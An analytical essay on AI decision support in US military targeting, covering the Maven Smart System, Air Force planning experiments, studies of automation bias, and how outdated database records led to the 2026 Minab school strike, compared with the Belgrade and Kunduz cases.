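Whether a network can cause an unintended war depends partly on the definition. Quackenbush calls a war "accidental" if nobody decided to start it, and few wars could fit that definition because somebody usually has to order an attack. The political scientist Jervis calls a war inadvertent if states could have avoided it without sacrificing their core values, which covers many more cases. The Tonkin strikes were not accidental in Quackenbush's sense, because Johnson ordered them, but the reason he gave was false. A network is more likely to contribute to a war by giving decision-makers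 misleading information than by starting one without them.

As with the five nuclear false alarms, a run of safe outcomes cannot show that the risk is small. Bennett's *Historical Case Study* counts 13 close calls in which a nuclear weapon might have exploded by accident or without authority, though none did. Suppose that one in a hundred military accidents leads to war. Thirty accidents would then pass without a war 74 per cent of the time, but the next thirty would still carry a 26 per cent chance of at least one. Bennett recommends studying individual cases closely, because the details can show how near each one came to disaster.

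The known cases are a biased sample. Governments keep some accidents secret, and historians may classify an incident that leads to fighting as a pretext. Most of the well-known accidents also happened between governments that wanted to avoid a larger war. They are weak evidence about an accident during a major war between nuclear powers, when each side is attacking the other's satellites and data links.

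## What AI decision support does and how fast it works

A data link carries reports that a radar or a person has made. The Maven Smart System, the US military's main decision-support software, also produces its own reports by picking out objects in images, and it recommends weapons to use against them. American forces reportedly used it heavily in the 2026 war with Iran. Much of what the public knows about it comes from Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, whose book on the programme came out that year.

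### From image to strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Google supplied early software but did not renew its contract after employees protested. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then built the Maven Smart System, which puts the AI's findings on a map together with other intelligence. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington research institute, describes functions that run roughly in this order:

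1. Data feeds. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024 and has reportedly added many since. They include drone video, satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Breaking Defense (2025) adds readiness reports from friendly units and social media posts.
2. Detection. Computer-vision models search the images for objects such as vehicles and draw a yellow box around each possible target.
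3. Fusion. The software plots these detections and the other reports on one map, so an analyst can compare a drone picture with a radar return from the same place.
4. Validation. A person confirms or rejects the label the model has attached.
5. Pairing. An algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike the target, comparing time to strike, distance and fuel.
6. Approval. A commander decides, and an operator sends the order from the same screen.
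7. Assessment. Staff watch the result through drones or other sensors.

Much of the time is saved between these steps. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that staff used to move detections by hand among eight or nine systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven at the start, recalled that analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. His figure is from memory, but it is consistent with how slowly command posts worked in the 2000s.

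People do less of the work in the decision cycle than they used to. In the interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson said the Maven team had counted six points in the cycle that involved a person. Computers were taking over three of them, and at one the person was becoming a supervisor. Her reporting on this dates from 2023 and 2024. The commander still makes the final decision to strike. Officials often promise that there will always be a "human in the loop", but Pentagon policy requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which could mean supervision.

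### Where the language models fit

Language models were added to Maven later. In November 2024 Palantir announced that it would bring Claude, a model made by Anthropic, to classified networks. CSIS reports that Claude then provided Maven's language abilities. Analysts can question the system in ordinary English, search documents they have uploaded and ask for possible courses of action. Sean Batir, a former technology chief of the programme, told Manson that the models can also take in thousands of detections and look for patterns over time. Batir had earlier told SpaceNews that the aim was to compress information for analysts.

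The language models speed up the steps that lead to a decision, as Manson explained in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, but they do not find targets in the images. This changes the kind of error a reviewer has to catch, because an analyst can check a yellow box by looking at the picture inside it but has to check a written summary against the reports behind it. A summary can also bring back double counting if an analyst treats it as support for a detection that the model used to write it. Manson says the system tags every piece of data so that people can trace it, which would expose the repetition if somebody checked.

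Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that debates about military AI should name the particular system, because a criticism of one kind often does not apply to another. Maven contains several kinds of AI, and the language model inside it may change. In 2026 Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon "any lawful use" of Claude and kept its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Donald Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months. Other companies have agreed to supply models for classified networks, and those models may make different mistakes from Claude's.

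### How Maven spread

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps first tried the system in August 2020, in a test that did not go especially well, according to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026). By 2022 the corps relied on it. After Russia invaded Ukraine that year, the corps passed the locations of Russian forces to the Ukrainians. It passed 70 locations on some days and 267 on the busiest, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book.

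The number of users has grown quickly, though not every account holder uses the system regularly. Central Command had about 13,000 accounts in 2024 but only about 2,500 regular users, one of its admirals told Breaking Defense (2024). Defense Daily's *Maven Adoption Quadruples In Past Year* reported that in 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which then managed much of the programme, said use had quadrupled in a year to about 20,000 people. CSIS estimates about 80,000 users in 2026, but it extrapolates from Palantir's own claim that the number doubles every six months.

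By early 2026 every US combatant command had Maven licences. NATO bought its own version, which received full security approval in a year, according to CSET's *Coalition Operations*. In March the Pentagon ordered that Maven become a permanent programme in its budget and tied it to CJADC2, the plan to connect all US forces. The Pentagon's AI chief said in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). Replacing several systems with one prevents errors in copying data between them. But it also removes the chance that a disagreement between two systems will alert somebody to a mistake, and a fault in the remaining system can reach every command that uses it.

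### Targets a day

Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them, Manson told GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). An unnamed NGA official in her book describes the same fivefold rise and credits computer vision with an earlier tenfold gain, which would imply a starting point of about 100 a day. No official document with these figures is public, and "process" could mean anything from drawing a box to completing a file for a commander.

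The figures for strikes come from Central Command and count something different:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 1,000 a day, then 5,000 | Targets Maven could process, according to Manson |
| More than 1,000 | Targets struck in the first 24 hours of the Iran war |
| 5,500 | Targets struck by 11 March 2026, the twelfth day |
| More than 12,000 | Targets struck by early April |

The campaign therefore averaged about 460 strikes a day over the first twelve days and about 300 a day up to early April, far below the claimed capacity of 5,000. Aircraft, munitions and approvals evidently limited the campaign more than Maven's processing speed did.

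CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Manson told Hendrix that the total "doesn't have to be because of AI". That caution is justified, because planners can choose targets for the opening of a war long in advance, and a first day with 1,000 strikes may reflect months of preparation. Finding and hitting mobile launchers in the second week would be a better test of speed.

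Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, said on 11 March that AI tools could cut processes from hours, and sometimes days, to seconds. The whole kill chain still takes a long time if its other steps stay slow, as Amdahl's law implies.

Advocates most often cite a comparison of staff numbers. In exercises, about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps using Maven matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory studied the system, and CSET published the comparison in 2024. Even if the hundredfold figure is right, Maven did not account for the whole reduction in staff, since satellite links, drones and precise weapons also improved over those twenty years. Exercises also lack much of what slows a real cell, such as an enemy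 who moves, jams and hides among civilians.

### How accurate the detections are

The best-known accuracy figures are from February 2024, when Manson reported in Bloomberg that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps identified a tank correctly 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in snow. The models tested are now nearly three years old, but they had already improved on earlier versions. Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. When the war in Ukraine began, the algorithms could not cope with snow or tanks, and engineers retrained them overnight on new images.

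Newer statements give no percentages. NGA's undated web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists improving the models to "meet or exceed human detection" among the ways the programme has helped commanders. CSIS says that performance has improved dramatically "by all accounts". Both claims are plausible, given how fast image recognition has advanced, and it would be a mistake to quote 60 per cent as Maven's accuracy in the Iran war. But nobody outside the programme can say what the right number is.

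A commander needs to know both how many tanks the model misses and how many of the objects it labels as tanks are something else, so a single percentage is not enough. When real targets are rare, as missiles were for the Patriot crews of 2003, most detections are false even with a good detector.

### AI against human planners

The most informative public tests of speed are three experiments, called DASH, that the US Air Force held in 2025 as part of the Advanced Battle Management System, its contribution to CJADC2. Software teams built tools to produce courses of action, which are outline plans that assign tasks to aircraft and weapons and set their order. According to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), the Air Force said the tools in the first experiment sped up planning sevenfold without adding mistakes.

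In the second, planners had to match a given set of aircraft and weapons to a given set of targets. The third mixed ordinary Air Force problems, such as planning an air strike or moving aircraft from a damaged base, with less familiar ones, such as protecting a disabled ship. Its participants came from the United States, Canada and Britain.

| | Human planners | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, speed | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds |
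| DASH 2, quality | | "On par" with people, though not all plans would have worked |
| DASH 3, speed | About 19 minutes | Under 1 minute |
| DASH 3, quality | 48% of plans viable | 97% viable for the best tool |

In the second experiment the tools took 0.8 seconds to produce a plan and the people took 320, so the tools were about 400 times as fast. A general on the project said the tools' errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather. Each tool had taken two weeks to build. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90.

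Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. Checking 6,000 solutions at one minute each would take a person 100 hours. Even the ten plans generated in eight seconds would take 20 minutes to check at two minutes each, longer than the human planners took to write their three. The software saves time if it can rank its plans reliably, so that people need to check only the first few.

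The 97 per cent in the third experiment is the more striking result, because the best tool was better than the humans as well as faster. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, does not say how many plans the graders scored or how the other tools did. Seven teams took part, and the best of seven will usually look better than a typical one. The speed figures are also slightly inconsistent. The Air Force says the tools took less than a minute, but also that they were "up to 90%" faster, which would mean about two minutes against the humans' 19.

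In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, explains why the human planners did badly. The organisers had deliberately put them under stress and outside their normal training. One planner was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, but the human planners forgot or misremembered some of the material. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use.

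The third experiment also left out most of the weather, because the simulation could not handle it, though staff added events such as airfield closures by hand. A tool that chose the wrong sensor for cloudy conditions, the kind of mistake reported from the second experiment, might so have gone unnoticed. Still, 97 against 48 is a wide gap, and real staffs also face unfamiliar problems under stress. The result is good evidence that software can write a sound first plan from well-prepared data, but it shows little about the rest of the job. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for use and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

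### What volume does to review

The time available to check each target depends on how many people are checking:

minutes per target = reviewers on duty × 1,440 ÷ targets per day

With 20 reviewers on duty round the clock, which takes 60 people working eight-hour shifts, each target can get about 29 minutes of review at 1,000 targets a day and under 6 minutes at 5,000. If two people have to check every target, these times halve.

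Suppose that 1 per cent of the records are wrong. At 1,000 a day that makes 10 wrong records, and reviewers who catch 90 per cent of them miss one. At 5,000 a day there are 50 wrong records, and if hurried reviewers catch only half, they miss 25:

| | 1,000 a day | 5,000 a day, with 100 reviewers | 5,000 a day, with 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per target | 29 | 29 | Under 6 |
| Wrong records | 10 | 50 | 50 |
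| Share caught | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Errors missed | 1 | 5 | 25 |

The higher volume alone raises the number of missed errors from 1 to 5 a day, and the lower catch rate raises it to 25. Reviewers would have to catch 98 per cent of errors to keep missed errors at one a day. The staffing, error rate and catch rates are illustrative, because the Pentagon has published none of them.

Reviewers do not have to spend equal time on every target. If 4,000 of the 5,000 are easy and take two minutes each, the same 20 reviewers still have about 21 minutes for each of the other 1,000. A sensible staff would divide its time this way, but this approach depends on correctly sorting the easy cases from the hard ones. A building whose use changed after its last database entry may look like an easy case, and the strike on a school in Minab has made this a pressing concern.

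The available evidence suggests that human review can be very quick in practice. In Manson's 2024 article, a targeting officer said he could sign off as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, against 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. He described agreeing with the software as "Accept. Accept. Accept." Others may have checked the targets before they reached him, so each may have received more than 45 seconds of scrutiny. But if every reviewer assumes that somebody else will look carefully, several quick checks can provide little more scrutiny than one. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

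### Whether people follow wrong advice

A 2022 experiment by Horowitz and Kahn, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, tested part of the claim that reviewers accept too much. People with the least background in AI tended to distrust it slightly, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice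 was right and whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice, where people could have checked the advice against the picture:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to follow wrong advice, share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the advice was right, share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |
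| Estimated chance of following wrong advice when it was given | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row, which adjusts for differences such as age and skill at the task, is the most useful for judging a reviewer. In that row, cadets make this mistake less than half as often as the public, but still about one time in twelve.

Kahn and colleagues also conclude that people were much more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, but the figures support this less well. Cadets received AI advice in 44 per cent of their rounds. At five easier rounds each, that would give about 519 easier rounds with AI advice, and the researchers count 516. Their total therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer, so many of the "rejections" were probably agreements.

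The researchers also cite the *Vincennes* as a case of a crew rejecting correct information from a machine, saying that Aegis had identified the airliner. Aegis had the right data but had not identified the aircraft to the crew as an airliner.

The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that training explains it. They cannot prove this, because the public took the test three years before the cadets did and cadets differ from other students in more than training. Judging ten aircraft in a 12-minute survey is also very different from judging the four-hundredth target of a night shift. The test could not measure errors of omission, such as missing a danger because the software raised no alarm.

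Two findings bear directly on Maven. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a person or an AI. In the experiment, that description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Real operators who rely on such descriptions need them to be true, which is a reason to publish test results at least within the force. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people made more of these errors with automation that was constantly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Better detection could therefore reduce the number of wrong records while making reviewers less likely to spot those that remain.

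### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay treat AI as a way to make prediction easier. By prediction they mean filling in missing information, such as whether a blurred shape is a tank. A decision also needs data to predict from, and judgement about which outcomes matter, such as whether destroying the tank is worth the risk to the family next door. When prediction becomes easier, people use more of it, and data and judgement become more valuable. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect armed forces to need better data and more judgement, and expect enemies to attack both, for example by planting false data or creating situations that are new to the software.

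They argue that automation works well where the data are good and the aims are clear, as in much of logistics. Where the data are good but the aims are hard to weigh, people and machines should work together. The danger is automating a task whose aims look clear but whose data are poor.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue for adopting AI decision support. They point out that staffs already make terrible mistakes without AI, such as the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. They add that software does not get tired and can read far more than any staff. They want to extend Maven-like tools to ammunition supply, because artillery that finds targets faster will also run out of shells faster, and to the air tasking cycle, which still takes 72 hours, as it did when it frustrated General McPeak in 1991.

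A former member of the Maven team told Manson that an algorithm would never have fired the shot in a friendly-fire incident he witnessed in 2011, and that "the machine can't be worse than a human". The Patriot computer that classified a British Tornado as a missile is a counterexample to the second claim. The first might be true, but he offered no test of it.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say the main obstacle to their plans is getting data, much of which sits in individual units' slides and spreadsheets, rather than writing software. Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument predicts this, so the two positions are closer than they look. The third Air Force experiment also fits that argument, since the winning company had put a lot of work into preparing the data and people had written the commander's intent into the briefing papers.

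They disagree about how much judgement people can supply in advance. If a commander can write down which targets and how much risk to civilians are acceptable, software can apply those rules 5,000 times a day. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the 18th Airborne Corps during its early support for Ukraine, told Manson that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". Written rules work best for cases people foresaw, and wars regularly produce others. Judgement can also become more valuable while fewer people exercise it. If 20 people do the work of 2,000, each of them decides far more and has fewer colleagues to object. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* argues that safeguards have not kept pace with this use, and calls for secure, reliable systems under meaningful oversight.

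Manson noted in April 2026 that the United States had struck more than 12,000 targets in Iran without yet achieving its aims. Maven can help a staff find and strike a target sooner, but political leaders still have to decide, outside the targeting cycle, whether destroying it would advance those aims.

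## Old records and lost corrections: the Minab school strike

Much of the information behind the first American strikes on Iran was more than ten years old. One record described a naval base in the southern city of Minab that belonged to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a force separate from Iran's regular military. Part of the base had since become a primary school, Shajareh Tayyebeh. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit the school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children.

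The Pentagon announced an investigation in March and has not published its findings. ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026), a dispatch dated 27 November, reports that Washington had not accepted responsibility, although Admiral Cooper of Central Command had linked the damage to an American attack when he spoke to the House of Representatives in May. Nearly everything known about the cause therefore comes from satellite images and officials who spoke to reporters anonymously. The officials largely agree on how the record came to be wrong but disagree about who should have noticed the error.

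### From naval base to school

In satellite images from 2013, the building stands inside the base. By 2016, a fence separated it from the rest of the base and it had its own entrance. A playground and sports markings appeared later. An image from December 2025 shows dozens of children in the yard, according to Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a summary of CNN's reporting. Livingstone notes in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) that the school also had its own website.

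An American intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which recounts a *Los Angeles Times* investigation. Other people reviewed the building several times, and nobody changed the entry.

The same article cites a *New York Times* finding that the imagery used for the target was seven years old. If so, the satellite took the picture about three years after the fence went up. A newer image would have helped, especially one with children in it, but the old one should have shown that the site had changed. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, an essay by a former American intelligence officer, gives a plausible reason why reviewers missed it. Someone who has looked at hundreds of targets finds it easier to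 leave an existing assessment alone than to argue for changing it. The officer admits to speculating about what happened at Minab.

The school's ties to the base may also have made the mistake easier to make. According to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, it was one of more than 30 schools set up for families close to the Guard and other state institutions, and some pupils were the children of officers at the base. These ties did not make the school a military target, but an analyst who saw a new fence might have assumed that the Guard had only divided its own property.

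On the morning of the strike, staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran and phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. Missiles hit at about 10:45, while many pupils were still waiting. Bloomberg's sources say two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school, while Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* says three struck the compound. The Associated Press could not verify how many hit the school itself.

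The counts of the dead also differ. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, gave its count to Associated Press. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* gives the figures from Amnesty International and Iranian state media, and Tehran Times' *Minab hosts Women’s Day rally commemorating Shajareh Tayyebeh School victims* gives the Iranian authorities' final toll.

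| Who counted | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | 123 identified |
| Iranian authorities, final toll | 168 | Not stated |
| Iranian state media | At least 182 | 168 |

The highest figure, 168 children and 14 teachers, is probably a mistake. The official total for everybody is also 168, so somebody seems to have mistaken that total for the number of children and added the teachers again. Airwars' range is the most reliable because it rests on 157 people the group identified by name.

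### An old database and its late replacement

The official target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s, and analysts still enter much of its content by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which oversees it, has been building a replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). MARS is meant to automate much of this work but is years behind schedule. The Decoder reports that GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020, and that some target data for Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

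The former intelligence officer supposes that the Minab base had a single entry with one catalogue number, and that analysts had listed an aim point for each building under it. If that is right, the school would have remained an aim point until someone removed it. The New York Times (2026) reported that the DIA had coded the school building as military, and that Iran's navy had not been among the agency's top priorities. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* explains that officers are supposed to check old DIA data against imagery from the NGA, the Pentagon's mapping and satellite-image agency.

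Even a slow rate of change makes old entries risky. Suppose that one military site in a thousand turns to civilian use each year. The chance that an entry has gone out of date in this way after *t* years is

1 − 0.999^*t*

which is 0.1 per cent after one year and about 1 per cent after ten. A list of 1,000 targets would then contain about one such site if every record were a year old, and about ten if every record were ten years old. The rate is invented, but the tenfold difference hardly depends on it.

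Analysts knew the records were old but did not have time to update them all before the war. According to Harici, they started with mobile targets and sites that threatened American forces, and left fixed buildings until later. This order makes sense if the main worry is missing the target, since a launcher can be moved overnight. But a building's occupants can change, and a missile aimed at its correctly recorded position could then hit the new occupants.

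### Who should have caught it

Bloomberg published the fullest account of the Pentagon's inquiry in September. Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times quotes Palantir as replying that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". The company also says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

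Both statements may be accurate. Because Maven shows so many sources side by side, an officer could easily assume that the software had compared them. Palantir has since built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for reasons to disqualify it. This suggests that such a check was possible, but not that Palantir had promised it or the Pentagon had asked for it. The contract and the training material, which would show what staff had reason to expect, are not public.

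In July, CNN reported a different explanation. Three sources said that both databases carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date and needed another check, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of them said the motive was "expediency" and that the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

This is hard to reconcile with Bloomberg's report that confidence in the site's military label stayed high at every stage. Commanders may have waived the warnings for a whole batch of targets and later reviewers never saw them, or reviewers may have seen them and thought the entry was sound despite its age. No published account says whether anybody saw a warning on the Minab record. This matters legally because, as Human Rights Watch's *Iran* notes, a serious violation of the laws of war is a war crime if the person responsible acted deliberately or recklessly.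 A commander who knew the record was unreliable would be closer to recklessness than one who trusted it. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission said there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab.

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, blamed the people who build target lists. His sources were former military officials and others familiar with parts of the campaign. They described Minab as a deliberate target, meaning planners chose it in advance, and said reviewers would have looked at it again in the day or two before the strike. The reviewers could have asked for software to compare old and new images, but nobody could say whether they did. Albergotti thinks AI would probably not have made this mistake. That is possible, but nobody has tested it, and the software in use did not prevent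 the strike.

The evidence supports his narrower point that no AI system mistook the school for a base, since people had labelled the building as military long before Maven existed, but it does not rule out that the software contributed to the strike. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that it is more useful to ask how AI amplifies existing intelligence failures. Staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets within days, partly because negotiations had collapsed shortly before the attack. Without Maven, they might have had to choose fewer targets or work from the same old records by hand, as American planners had done in earlier wars.

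Cuts to civilian-protection staff removed another chance to notice the school. Central Command's team fell from ten people to one, and The New Indian Express reports that nobody on it reviewed the site. Straight Arrow News reports that officials later refilled a handful of posts for the Iran campaign. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre, told Associated Press that cuts there had stopped work on the no-strike lists, which record schools, hospitals and other protected places, but that the lists were already known to be out of date while he was there. Ten people would have had a better chance than one of finding the school, especially since it had a public website, but the old lists might have misled them too.

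Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the target, but their checks were less independent than they sound. A lawyer mainly assesses whether a naval base is a lawful target and how many civilians are nearby, and relies on the intelligence staff to identify the site as a naval base. Reviewers who rely on the same entry tend to fail together, like warning sensors that share a fault.

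### Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The CIA had proposed the building as a target, believing it was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, which was in fact a few hundred yards away. That July, CIA director George Tenet told Congress that officers had worked out the headquarters' position from street addresses, using a map-reading technique too rough for aiming bombs.

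Checks for protected buildings found nothing because several databases still placed the embassy at its former address, so searching a second database repeated the first one's mistake. Several agencies then validated the target, but the former intelligence officer, who served in that war, explains that they were repeating the CIA's own error. This is the same double counting that occurs among ships and radars in an air picture, but here it occurred among agencies. The target also appeared on a slide for President Bill Clinton.

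One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the arms agency and telephoned colleagues in Europe. According to Tenet, those doubts never reached anyone senior enough to stop the strike. So a correction existed at Belgrade too, but junior officials passed it on by telephone while the official target file carried the wrong position.

There was also pressure to find many targets in 1999, when NATO's commander wanted 2,000. But the CIA had the arms agency's location wrong from the start, so a careful check of the original work could have exposed the error. The Minab entry had once been correct, so only a comparison with current conditions could have shown that it was wrong.

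After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the US government told the State Department to inform intelligence agencies whenever a foreign embassy moved, and ordered faster updates to the no-strike databases. The first reform covered only embassies, so it did not help protect a school in Iran, where the United States had no embassy.

### Kunduz, 2015

A missing link contributed more directly to a strike in Afghanistan. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières and killed at least 42 people. The charity had sent the hospital's coordinates to American forces days earlier, and the hospital was on the no-strike list.

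According to the US military's investigation, the aircraft took off 69 minutes early to help troops in combat, so its crew left without a full briefing or the no-strike list. The list could have reached them in flight, but the aircraft's data link failed, which also stopped them from sending video or exchanging electronic messages. They were looking for a government building that the Taliban had captured. The coordinates they had received led their sensors to an open field, so they chose the nearest large building that resembled the description, which was the hospital.

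With a working link, the crew might have received the no-strike list and their headquarters could have watched their video. The investigation also found a simpler failure, unrelated to equipment. About a minute before firing, the crew gave their headquarters at Bagram the coordinates of the target building. Staff there had the no-strike list, which included the hospital, but nobody checked the coordinates against it. Hospital staff telephoned American officers about ten minutes after the firing began, but the attack continued for many more minutes.

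| | Belgrade | Kunduz | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attackers believed | The embassy was an arms agency | The hospital was a building held by the Taliban | The school was part of a naval base |
| Where the correct information was | With diplomats and others who knew the new address | On the no-strike list at headquarters | In an analyst's note from 2019 |
| Why it did not stop the strike | The databases had the old address | The aircraft's link failed, and headquarters did not compare coordinates | The analyst's tool had no connection to the target database |

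At Kunduz, one radio call could have supplied the information, whereas at Minab it had been unavailable to the strike's planners for about seven years. A more reliable radio would have helped at Kunduz, and connecting the analyst's tool to the database would have helped at Minab, but in both cases someone would also have had to check the information.

### Why the entry travelled and the note did not

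Through an established process, planners copied the Minab entry from the database into a target list, Maven displayed it with other intelligence, and staff converted it into coordinates for a missile. Each step repeated the label "military", which made it look better established. There was no process for passing on the analyst's note from the tool where it was written.

Links spread whatever the source contains. If a program had copied every analyst's remark into MIDB, it would have copied the 2019 note, but also the remarks of analysts who were wrong. An analyst who mistook a clinic for a barracks could have passed that mistake to every planner in the force.

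A single credible note that a building may be a school could be enough to pause a strike, while adding a building to the target list could require separate evidence. This rule would delay some strikes, though a day's delay usually does little harm when the target is a fixed building on a list prepared in advance. An enemy that learned of the rule might also try to make its bases look like schools.

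A correction to the database also has to reach every copy of the entry. If an analyst amends the database after planners have exported a list, the old label stays in slides, war plans and ships' mission files. The former intelligence officer thinks the Minab building was probably in a contingency plan for years. A system that tracks which lists use an entry could withdraw it from all of them.

The same problem continued after the strike. In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, Cohen reported in July that the first two stages of damage assessment had shown within a week that the United States was responsible. Leaders had not ordered the third stage, in which DIA analysts usually go through all the intelligence. Central Command had restricted what investigators learned from interviews to a handful of officers, although commanders still launching strikes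 could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. A US official replied that the internal inquiry replaced the third stage because the case needed investigators from outside the agencies involved. The need for outside investigators is a good reason to keep the DIA from judging its own work, but a weak reason to withhold a warning about old records from people still using them.

### Remedies for stale target data

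Finishing MARS and connecting the separate tools to it would address the most immediate fault behind the strike. That alone would not be enough, because reviewers did not correct the entry even when they had images of the site. Some targeting specialists also want software to check each target against public sources such as Google Maps and flag discrepancies to a person.

Suppose ten targets on a list of 1,000 are now in civilian use. A map check finds eight of them and wrongly flags 3 per cent of the other 990, or about 30. Reviewers then have 38 cases to examine. At half an hour each, that takes 19 hours, which three analysts could finish in a day. The warnings in the old databases were much less useful. If most records on a list are ten years old, an age warning appears on most of them, and checking all 1,000 at the same rate would take 500 hours. Commanders in a hurry are more likely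 to dismiss a warning that appears on nearly every target.

The map check still misses two sites in this example, and only about one flag in five is correct, so reviewers might learn to dismiss these flags too. Real performance would depend on the maps. Public maps are thin in some countries and may contain errors copied from one another, and an enemy could label a command post as a kindergarten. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look, not automatically remove a target. Staff would also have to download map data for a whole country in advance, because looking up individual sites on a public service could reveal the target list.

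At Minab such a check would probably have worked, because the school had a website and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings. The check would have to compare individual buildings rather than whole compounds, though, because software that looked only at the centre of the site might have missed a school in one corner of a base.

Another remedy is to make the existing checks harder to skip. American doctrine makes target vetting, in which analysts test the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target, optional. A former senior intelligence official told the *Los Angeles Times* it would be unthinkable to omit it on the first day of a new campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command carried it out. The Pentagon could require vetting for any fixed target whose record is older than, say, two years.

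Such a rule needs independent enforcement. According to Harici's summary, targets already needed a senior officer's approval to join the strike list, but by CNN's account the officers responsible for that approval let the old records through. Giving the decision to a civilian-protection team outside the planning staff would separate it from the pressure to fill the list. The team would need enough people, because one person at Central Command could not have done this work for 1,000 targets.

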